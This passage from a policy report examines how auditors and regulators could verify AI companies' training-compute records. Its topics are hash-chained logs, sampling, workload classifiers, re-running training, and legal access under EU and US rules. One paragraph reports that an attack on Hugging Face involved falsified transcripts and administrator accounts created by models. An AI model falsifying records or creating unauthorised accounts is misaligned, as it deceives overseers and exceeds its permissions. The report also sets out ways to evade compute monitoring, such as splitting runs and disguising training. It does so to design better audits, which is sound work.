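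Traffic can also show whether two sites are training a model together. In the simplest method, the sites exchange an update for every weight after each step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that is 800 gigabytes about every six seconds, or more than a trillion bits a second, which would be hard to overlook. But some methods let each site train alone and combine the results only every few hundred steps. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would reduce the average to about two billion bits a second, an ordinary amount for a large data centre. Moving a run between sites is even less visible, because a five-terabyte checkpoint takes less than seven minutes to send over a connection of 100 billion bits a second.

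An inspector on site can count the machines and check a random sample of them against the scheduler's records. The sample has to come from the floor plan, because a list exported from the scheduler would leave out any machines missing from its records. If the scheduler omits 5% of machines, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In a fleet of a million chips, 0.33% of the chips could be enough to pass the European threshold in three months, and the sample would need about 900 machines to have the same chance of catching an omission that small.

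Inspectors can inspect only the sites they know about. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could also verify their approximate location by proving that they are close to trusted landmarks. This could reveal that a chip had moved to an undeclared site, if it had the necessary hardware.

### Under-reported and undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues distinguish under-reported runs from undeclared ones. If a company reports too little compute for a known model, the regulator can ask for its records and compare the two estimates of training compute. A company that lied carefully could make the estimates agree. A cloud bill for the cluster that trained the model would be harder to adjust, but it wouldn't cover stages that ran elsewhere.

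Finding an undeclared run depends on whistleblowers or on monitoring large clusters. Employees may know about a run that appears in no outside record, but they also need to know it should have been declared. An engineer who trained one stage of a model might reasonably assume that someone else had reported the total. Monitoring doesn't depend on anyone speaking up, but it has to cover fairly small clusters to be effective. About 3,250 H100s can pass the European threshold in ninety days, and fewer can do it given more time.

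A released model can sometimes provide evidence of the hardware used to train it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories show signs of training on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. According to the newsletter, Chinese companies can get those chips only by renting or smuggling them. Even if the analysis is right, it can't show how many chips a laboratory used or where they were. It also wouldn't help with a model that a company kept secret.

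### Split runs and companies with their own cloud

A company can stay below a reporting threshold at every provider by dividing its work. Suppose it rents 2,000 H100s from each of four providers for ninety days. Each provider sees about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, but together they supply 2.5 × 10^25. The company could train on the four clusters one after another, carrying a checkpoint from each to the next, so it wouldn't need to connect them.

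A single regulator could still calculate the total if it received all the providers' records and could tell that the four customers were the same company. It would need reports on customers well below the threshold, and it would need to know who owns each customer, since the company could rent through four subsidiaries. Even then, the total would show only that the company had enough capacity to train such a model. The company might have used the four clusters for unrelated work.

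An AI developer that owns its cloud business could disguise a training run as a rental by an outside customer. To test for this, an auditor can match customers' logged hours to payments from outside the developer's corporate group. For example, a customer logged as using 5,000 GPUs for ninety days should have paid about $21.6 million at two dollars per GPU-hour. Discounts and free trials would complicate the comparison, but a large customer that never paid anything would warrant further investigation.

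### Rented chips abroad

Compute in another country is harder to account for because the owner, the provider and the customer may each be subject to different laws. An audit of every data centre in China, for example, would miss the chips that China uses abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips make up about a fifth of China's compute supply, and a third of the compute it can use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, although the newsletter describes its figures as illustrative.

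In November 2026, the United States introduced a rule aimed at this kind of renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a "Country Group D:5" country. Country Group D:5 is a list of countries under US arms embargoes, including China.

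"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak rate in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre could provide 757 of them without a licence. In a year at 40% MFU, they would perform 9.4 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the European threshold for a single model, although the American rule limits computing power rather than training compute.

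To comply, a data centre has to find out several things about its customers:

- **Ownership.** The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the listed countries.
- **Who the compute is for.** According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also reaches customers that train or provide models for restricted companies.
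- **Amount.** Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across data centres linked to share resources and balance work as a single whole, even if the links are only digital.
- **Purpose, in one case.** No licence is necessary for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use, so a data centre relying on this exemption has to know what the chips are doing.

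Chip sellers must obtain information about these checks from the data centre. National Law Review quotes a note to the rule that treats a data centre's refusal or inability to answer as a "red flag". Unless the seller resolves it, the authorities presume that the seller knew about a prohibited use. Data centres therefore have a strong incentive to collect the information, because one that keeps no customer records may be unable to buy chips.

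The rule also applies when a data centre changes customers after receiving its chips, so one check at the time of sale isn't enough. Data centres that already provided significant compute to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November to get the licence they need to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need about their customers' customers.

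ChinaTalk cites Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips and is under criminal investigation, as an example of how computing capacity can reach Chinese companies through seemingly innocuous intermediaries. The newsletter also raises concerns about the exemption for recommender systems. The operator of the two largest data centres it tracks in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. That company may use much of its computing to recommend videos, but the same chips can train a language model. Even an operator that knows its customer's name and owner needs job records or similar evidence to tell how the chips are being used.

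The rule would give an auditor only some of the records needed to reconcile compute claims. It should produce records of who rented large amounts of capacity abroad, but it doesn't require data centres to record training runs or calculate FLOP. The customer restriction doesn't cover a European or American developer that rents the same chips for its own use. It also doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents them inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify that point.

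## Whether records kept by the company can be trusted

A log can account for every chip-hour and still contain false entries. If someone records a training run as "serving customers", the total still matches the cluster's capacity. To rely on the log, an auditor needs to know how false entries arise and whether anyone has changed entries after they were recorded, and has to test some entries against other evidence.

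### How entries become false

| Problem | Who could cause it | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error, such as a missing GPU count | Administrators who configure the scheduler | The same error in many unrelated jobs |
| Careless label | Anyone who submits jobs | A label that doesn't fit the job's script or chip activity |
| Convenient classification | Managers who define the categories, or staff who apply them | Doubtful cases that mostly go the company's way |
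| Deletion | Database administrators, or an automatic clean-up | Gaps in job numbers, or checkpoints that no job explains |
| Later editing | Job owners for some fields, administrators for more | Differences from backups and earlier reports |
| Work run outside the scheduler | Staff who can log in to machines directly | Power draw on machines that the log lists as idle |

A false entry can have several causes. A fine-tuning job may be labelled "evaluation" because of carelessness, a manager's preference or a recent edit. A backup would reveal a recent edit, but not whether the original label was careless or deliberate.

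It is hardest to prove that a company classified jobs to suit itself, because each decision may be defensible on its own. An auditor has to look at many decisions together. If the company put 36 of 40 doubtful jobs in the category that suits it, a second reviewer could classify all 40 again without seeing the company's choices.

AI agents with write access to a company's infrastructure could cause any of these problems, on purpose or by accident. For example, an agent might delete old records to free up disk space. The attack on Hugging Face involved falsified transcripts and administrator accounts that models had created. A company could therefore give a regulator a false log without knowing it, so it has its own reasons to protect its records.

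### Tamper-evident logs

Tamper-evident logging makes deletion and later editing detectable. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on records of AI agents' work, traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's method for time-stamping documents. It relies on hashes, the short codes that also identify checkpoints, and works as follows:

1. When a job starts, ends or changes, the logging program writes a new entry and numbers it.
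2. The program calculates a hash from the new entry and the previous entry's hash together. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.
3. At regular intervals, such as every hour, the company sends the latest hash and the number of entries to an outsider, who keeps them.
4. An auditor later recalculates all the hashes from the first entry onwards and compares the results with those the outsider holds.

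Real hashes are long, so this example uses a toy version. It makes each job's code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the job's GPU-hours and keeping the last four digits. The starting value is zero.

| Entry | GPU-hours | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86,016 | 0 × 7 + 86,016 = 86,016 | 6016 |
| 2 | 40,960 | 6016 × 7 + 40,960 = 83,072 | 3072 |
| 3 | 118,784 | 3072 × 7 + 118,784 = 140,288 | 0288 |

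The company files the code 0288 with a regulator. A month later, someone changes the second entry to 4,096 GPU-hours. That entry's code should now be 6208, but the log still contains 3072, so the auditor can see which entry is wrong.

A more careful person would also recalculate the later codes. The log would then be consistent, but its last code would be 2240, while the regulator holds 0288. The auditor would know that someone had changed the log but not which entry. If the regulator had received a code every hour, the first one that didn't match would narrow the search to entries from the hour before it.

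The toy version would miss a change of exactly 10,000 GPU-hours, because the last four digits would stay the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same hash. They also hash the whole entry, including the user and the label. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype that does this and reports the position of the first mismatch.

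The log can't be trusted unless someone outside the company helps check it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes an audit log for biosecurity screening, acknowledges that anyone who controls both the log and the program that checks it can rewrite the chain from any point. They can also remove entries from the end, because the first two entries of a three-entry chain are a valid chain on their own. To detect this, the outsider also needs to know the number of entries.

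A cloud provider can be a poor choice of outsider. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that Amazon's CloudTrail service protects cloud logs with hashes but requires trusting Amazon, which doesn't work if Amazon is a party to the dispute. Several large cloud providers also develop their own AI models.

Lodging hashes doesn't reveal any job details. If the company arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, it can also prove that a single entry belongs to the lodged log without showing the others. In the earlier example of a ninety-day log with 450,000 jobs, each proof would need about 19 hashes. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) can also erase private content, such as personal data, from old entries and still verify the chain, because the chain contains only hashes of that content.

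Slurm would need some adaptation, because its records change while a job runs and users can edit some fields afterwards. If a company hashed the database only at the end of each quarter, the hash would not reveal edits made during those three months. Logging each change as a new entry would be better, because it would keep the original label alongside the corrected one.

Even a perfect hash chain proves only that an entry hasn't changed since the company lodged its hash. A training job labelled "evaluation" from the start would pass every check, and a job that nobody logged would have no entry to check. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software detected all 28.

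### Sampling the log

Nobody can examine hundreds of thousands of jobs in detail, so an auditor has to choose some. If a share q of GPU-hours is in the wrong category and the auditor makes n random draws weighted by GPU-hours, the chance of drawing at least one misfiled job is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Share of GPU-hours misfiled | Chance with 30 draws | Chance with 59 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
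| 5% | 79% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.33% | 9% | 18% | 907 |

The last row matters for the largest companies because 0.33% of a million-H100 fleet could pass the European threshold in ninety days.

The auditor can weight the draws by numbering the GPU-hours in the log from first to last, choosing numbers at random and examining the jobs that contain them. A job with 100,000 GPU-hours is then 100,000 times as likely to be chosen as a job with one GPU-hour.

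Sampling every job with equal probability would be much less effective. Suppose a misfiled training run uses 5% of a cluster's GPU-hours but, because of restarts, appears as 400 of two million records. A sample of 59 records would have only about a 1.2% chance of including any of them.

The auditor can also limit the sample to the category that a company would want to misuse, as Dean and Larsen propose for non-capabilities research. Suppose a company reports 9% of its compute in that category, but 5 of the 9 percentage points are capabilities work. More than half of the GPU-hours in the category are then misfiled, and four draws have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

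Drawing a misfiled job doesn't help if the reviewer fails to recognise it. If reviewers notice only half of the misfiled jobs they see, the chance of catching a 5% error with 59 draws falls from 95% to 78%, and the auditor would need 119 draws to get back to 95%. A short project description written by the company may not be enough to identify a misfiled job, and reviewers would do better with the job's script, its settings and what the team did with the results. An auditor could measure reviewers' accuracy by including some jobs whose purpose is already known.

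The weights also depend on the log recording GPU-hours correctly. A large job recorded with a tenth of its chips is only a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be. Choosing random machines from the hardware inventory and random times, then finding the jobs that were running on those machines at those times, would avoid this.

### Comparing chip activity with the label

Telemetry can show whether a job matched its label. Training and inference use power in different patterns, because inference has no backward pass or weight update.

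*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 60 seconds of measurements, such as GPU power and memory use, could identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training. It used 3,430 labelled AI training jobs from a research cluster, and nobody was trying to disguise them. The best result was 93% accuracy, with data from the middle of a job. Data from the first minute gave lower accuracy, possibly because many jobs begin by loading data in similar ways.

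Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could tell training from other work when someone was trying to fool it. They read nine built-in counters once a second on nine GPU models, which didn't measurably slow the jobs. Overall accuracy was 98.2%. They designed the hardest disguises with knowledge of an earlier version of the program. When the program had not seen one of these types before, its accuracy on that type was between 43% and 87%. It detected at least 99.6% of training hidden across several GPUs.

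Rahman and Tajdari report that 3.06% of samples from workloads other than training were mistaken for training. A GPU that serves customers all day produces 2,880 half-minute samples, so about 88 of them would be false alarms at that rate. An auditor would have to look for long stretches of suspicious activity rather than react to each alarm.

The company's own software reads these counters, so it could report false values or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a program trained on the other three. It caught three of the disguises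 at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised the lowest figures to at least 98%. The probe is harder to deceive than the counters, but it requires physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current during work that an operator had declared, then looked for anything different, without using examples of forbidden work. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of testing, usually within about three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the same rate on 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 alarms a day.

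An operator could also undermine this method by training during the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the system stopped detecting one form of hidden training and still raised no alarm on declared work. Testing it with ordinary, undisguised training did not expose the fault. The experiments used one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters, conditions far from those of a working cluster.

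A perfect classifier could show that a job labelled "serving customers" was really training, but an auditor would still have the problems of separating safety research from capabilities research and of tracing generated text.

Power use is also a poor measure of how much work the chips did. Suppose a declared job could use anywhere from 100 to 150 megawatt-hours, depending on the number format, the data and the chips' settings. A company that completed the job with 100 could use another 50 for hidden work, and the meter reading would still be within the range expected for the declared job.

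Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, estimated this gap from measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, the hidden work could equal 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a faster format. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting the auditor repeat the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9% of full-speed capacity. If the same share applied to 100,000 H100s running for ninety days, it would still allow about 4.5 × 10^25 hidden operations, well above the European threshold.

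### Re-running part of the training

An auditor can test a training record more directly by repeating some of the training. The company provides two consecutive checkpoints, the data used between them in its original order, and the training settings. The auditor loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the data and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

The two sets of weights usually won't match exactly. Chips may add numbers in a different order the second time, which changes the rounding. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that a mismatch between hashes proves nothing by itself. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, make the same point about checking GPU calculations in general. The auditor needs to measure how far apart the weights are:

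error = distance between the re-run and reported weights ÷ average distance that the two moved from the starting checkpoint

An honest record should give an error close to zero. Several repeats of the same segment show how much variation is normal.

Inference may be easier to check. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that the results can match exactly if the operator also reports certain details of how the chips did the calculation. An auditor could then use a simple pass-or-fail test, for example on synthetic data.

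*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines re-running with less compute-intensive tests of every segment. One test uses the fact that a model does slightly better on data it has just seen than on similar data it hasn't. If a company invents a checkpoint, this advantage won't appear for the data it claims to have used. Another test requires the company to calculate its starting weights and data order from a hash of the dataset, so it can't choose them later to fit a false story.

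The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and re-running segments takes additional compute. Choi and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters and also examined public models with up to a billion. Their tests can miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few segments. They also don't apply to reinforcement learning, because the training data doesn't exist in advance. This is a growing problem as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning.

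Re-running training can be expensive for a large model. Suppose a company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and saved a checkpoint after each of 1,000 equal segments. Re-running ten segments would take about 210,000 GPU-hours, or $420,000 at two dollars per hour. If 5% of the segments were false, the auditor would have only a 40% chance of picking at least one of them. Re-running 59 segments would raise the chance to 95% and the cost to about $2.5 million. The company would also have to store about five petabytes of checkpoints, at five terabytes each.

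To re-run a segment of training, the auditor needs suitable hardware and access to the company's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest that the company could instead re-run the segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often, so that the auditor would only have to repeat a smaller piece. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes doing the re-run in a data centre that both sides trust.

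The company must not know in advance which segments the auditor will choose, or it could do those segments honestly and invent the rest. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer hashes the checkpoints and posts the result on a public ledger. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments to repeat.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that records a short fingerprint of the weights after every update, chains the fingerprints together and occasionally replays an update. For a model with two billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At the same overhead, a ninety-day run would take at most about 17 days longer. The practical version depends on a concealed program that the company runs but must be unable to copy or alter, which is a weak point if the company is determined to cheat.

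Re-running part of the training can confirm that certain data and settings led from one checkpoint to the next, which supports a calculation of compute from parameters and tokens. It doesn't confirm the GPU-hours in the job record, because the same updates could have taken longer on chips that were often idle.

### Signed reports from the chips

Chips could also sign statements about their own activity, as Petrie and colleagues propose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses reports on how much compute a workload used, which chips were connected, and where they were. It identifies resistance to tampering, protection of trade secrets, and cost as unsolved problems.

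Rahman and Tajdari say that a reliable system needs signed measurements, a protected way to read the counters, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. The signatures must also prevent a company from passing off old measurements as new. Kimpson and colleagues say that monitoring firmware with the necessary guarantees doesn't yet exist.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save a hash of part of the model's weights at random moments. An inspector could later read the hash and ask the company for the training record that explains it. Because a well-resourced owner could probably defeat a chip's electronic protections, inspectors would also check some chips for physical damage.

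Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to check. For a model trained with about 10^25 FLOP by a company with 100,000 H100s, 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the training run within 30 days of its end. For a model trained with 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 would be enough. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a hash every ten days on average and that the run continues to twice the stated amount of compute.

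Shavit's plan also needs a way to exempt chips doing other work, such as climate modelling. Until the firmware can reliably recognise AI training, its guarantee would cover only chips that a company agreed to have monitored. Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of logging weights on chips as medium and estimated in 2025 that it would take one to five years.

| Method | What it can test | Cost | Largest test or current stage | Main weakness |
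|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters | Whether a GPU is training | No measurable slowdown | Eight GPUs | The company's software reads the counters |
| Current probe | Whether activity fits the declared work | A probe and access to each monitored GPU | One GPU | False alarms and corrupted reference recordings |
| Re-running segments (Choi and colleagues) | Whether the declared data led to a checkpoint | 1.3% of training compute, plus the re-runs | Models with up to a billion parameters | Doesn't work for reinforcement learning |
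| Fingerprints of every update | Whether each declared update took place | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A model with two billion parameters | Relies on a program that runs on the company's machines |
| Signed hardware reports | Compute used, connections and location | Secure firmware, and possibly new chips | Research and design | Physical tampering |

An auditor could start with the methods that take few resources and use the more demanding ones on suspicious jobs. For example, chip activity might suggest that a job labelled "evaluation" was training, and the auditor could then ask for the job's checkpoints and re-run a segment.

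### Lessons from accounting and emissions monitoring

Financial auditors also rely on records kept by the company they are examining. In June 2002, the American telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which made it look profitable. Much of this was fees it paid to use other companies' networks. The payments were real, but they were recorded in the wrong category. WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries, which its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed.

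A tamper-evident ledger would have preserved those false entries. The US Congress responded to WorldCom and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, outside auditors must also give an opinion on those controls. An auditor of compute records could similarly test who can change a job's category, whether a second person must approve the change, and whether the team that ran the job can approve the change alone.

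Emissions monitoring offers a way to deal with missing records. Many American power plants have to measure their emissions continuously. If a monitor stops working, federal rules require the operator to fill the gap with a specified substitute value, which generally becomes less favourable to the operator the more often the monitor has been out of service. A regulator could treat compute the same way and count unexplained GPU-hours as training until the company shows what they were used for. In the earlier example of 100,000 H100s, the 10.8 million unexplained GPU-hours would then be enough to put a model over the European threshold, so the company would have a strong reason to find the missing records.

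## Who can obtain the records, and on what terms

All of these tests require the records. Most laws that mention training compute give officials the right to a figure or a summary, and only the European Commission has a clear power to request the underlying log. Elsewhere, an outsider usually needs the company's consent to see the log.

| Route | Who receives the information | What the company has to provide | Raw job records? |
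|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification (Article 52) | European Commission | Notice that a model meets the threshold | No |
| EU documentation (Article 53) | AI Office, on request | Technical documentation | No |
| EU information request (Article 91) | European Commission | Documentation and other necessary information | Yes, if necessary to assess compliance |
| EU evaluation (Article 92) | European Commission or its experts | Access to the model and systems around it | Possibly |
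| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of internal-use risk | No |
| New York RAISE Act | State officials | Registration and similar summaries | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor, from 2028 | Whatever the audit requires | Depends on the audit's scope |
| White House accord | Evaluators the company works with | Whatever the two sides agree | Not specified |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Six METR staff | Internal tools, with exclusions | Possibly |
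| OpenAI's agreements | Four organisations | Data selected for each assessment | Not mentioned |

### What the European Commission can demand

When a provider notifies the Commission under Article 52 of the AI Act, the Commission's guidelines call only for a compute total and a description of the estimate, not job records. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Annex XI, this documentation includes the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumed, and a provider can state all three in a few lines.

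The European Commission's *Article 91* is broader because it also lets officials request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". If a company says its model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could reasonably argue that it needs the job records to tell whether the company should have notified it. The company might reply that a cloud bill and a sample of step times are enough. The power is a few months old, so the courts have had little chance to decide what counts as necessary.

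The Commission must specify what information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Officials therefore need to know what to ask for. If they request "training compute records", they might receive a spreadsheet of totals, but if they request every scheduler entry, including restarts and archived jobs, they would receive the log.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model. *Article 92* mentions access through APIs and to source code, but not job logs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. Some employees can search the scheduler's database, so this wording might cover job records. But the access must suit a model evaluation,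 and the model may be hosted on a different cluster from the one that trained it. Article 91 seems the safer legal basis for requesting logs.

Under the regulation, the Commission can arrange to receive information in real time, which would let it collect an hourly hash of the job log to make tampering evident. It can also require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's access to a model. Auditors will need to know the dates of the resulting gap in the records, or it will look like tampering.

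The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, but it must consider whether they have had a contract with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator who already works inside an AI company might therefore be hard to appoint, even though few other outsiders know the company's systems as well.

dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, so a start-up with €50 million could in principle owe almost a third of its annual turnover.

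### What the Commission has requested so far

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage with providers informally before 2 August 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access.

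The Commission sent its first formal requests at the end of August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked about safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and asked how they complied with copyright rules. As Mondaq describes them, neither set asked about compute.

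The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told dpa in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments to test advanced models itself, so it doesn't have to rely only on what providers tell it. These tests can show what a model does but not how much compute was used to train it.

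### State laws in America

SB 53 gives California officials summaries of risk assessments. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. The Attorney General could probably subpoena job records during an investigation, but would first need a reason to open one.

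Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are more positive in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. They also say California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. ARI's criticism seems more accurate on compute, because an official who receives a quarterly summary has no records to compare it with.

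Two other California bills, introduced in 2025, dealt with the people who check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. Both bills could have made auditors more trustworthy, but an auditor would still have needed a company's agreement to see its scheduler logs.

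New York's RAISE Act adds registration and a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but the regular reports are still summaries. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditor's task is to check that a company follows its published safety framework, the auditor will have little reason to examine job records unless the framework makes a claim that depends on them, such as a limit on internal use.

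These state duties may not last. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill, shared with Congress by Anthropic, that would override significant parts of state law. A similar bill, if passed, could end the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In late September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters, the one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. It doesn't specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews or what they should see. Each company can therefore negotiate its own terms with evaluators it chooses.

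Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Employees can share information with METR as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

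Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes compute and training information as too commercially sensitive to publish, and says the company gives evaluators deep access instead. Compute isn't among the three categories excluded from that access, so METR may be able to see job records. But without details of the architecture, METR might be unable to check a training run's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) and would have to accept Anthropic's figure.

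Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier.

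OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what the four may receive, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using samples of the run's checkpoints and the model's attempts. These materials could help someone reconstruct the run's lineage, but the list doesn't include scheduler records or compute accounts.

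Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents them as meeting its commitments under the accord. Both can be right, because the accord requires much less than Altman promised.

### The dispute over publication

An evaluator who sees the records may still be unable to publish findings from them. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, although both had endorsed editorial independence the month before. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

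The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. Safeguards under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it could comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

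More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed timely publication, openness about limits on access, and private interviews with staff, which would be impossible if a company observer always had to be present.

Under its final terms with METR, Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are considerably better than those for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about that evaluation.

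Formal independence doesn't remove all pressure. METR and Redwood said their report on the Hugging Face attack left out nothing important to their conclusions except what OpenAI had redacted. But they admitted that their editing was influenced by concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Lilian Edwards, a law professor interviewed in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, called placing auditors alongside employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

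An unusual condition in Apollo's agreement prevents Apollo from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Job records would help Apollo establish information independently. If an engineer said that a model had been in internal use since March and a log showed the same thing, Apollo could publish that without OpenAI's confirmation.

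Underlying records can also correct the impression that a public summary gives. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been true, but a reader could easily have imagined a much smaller speedup.

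### What an audit needs besides access

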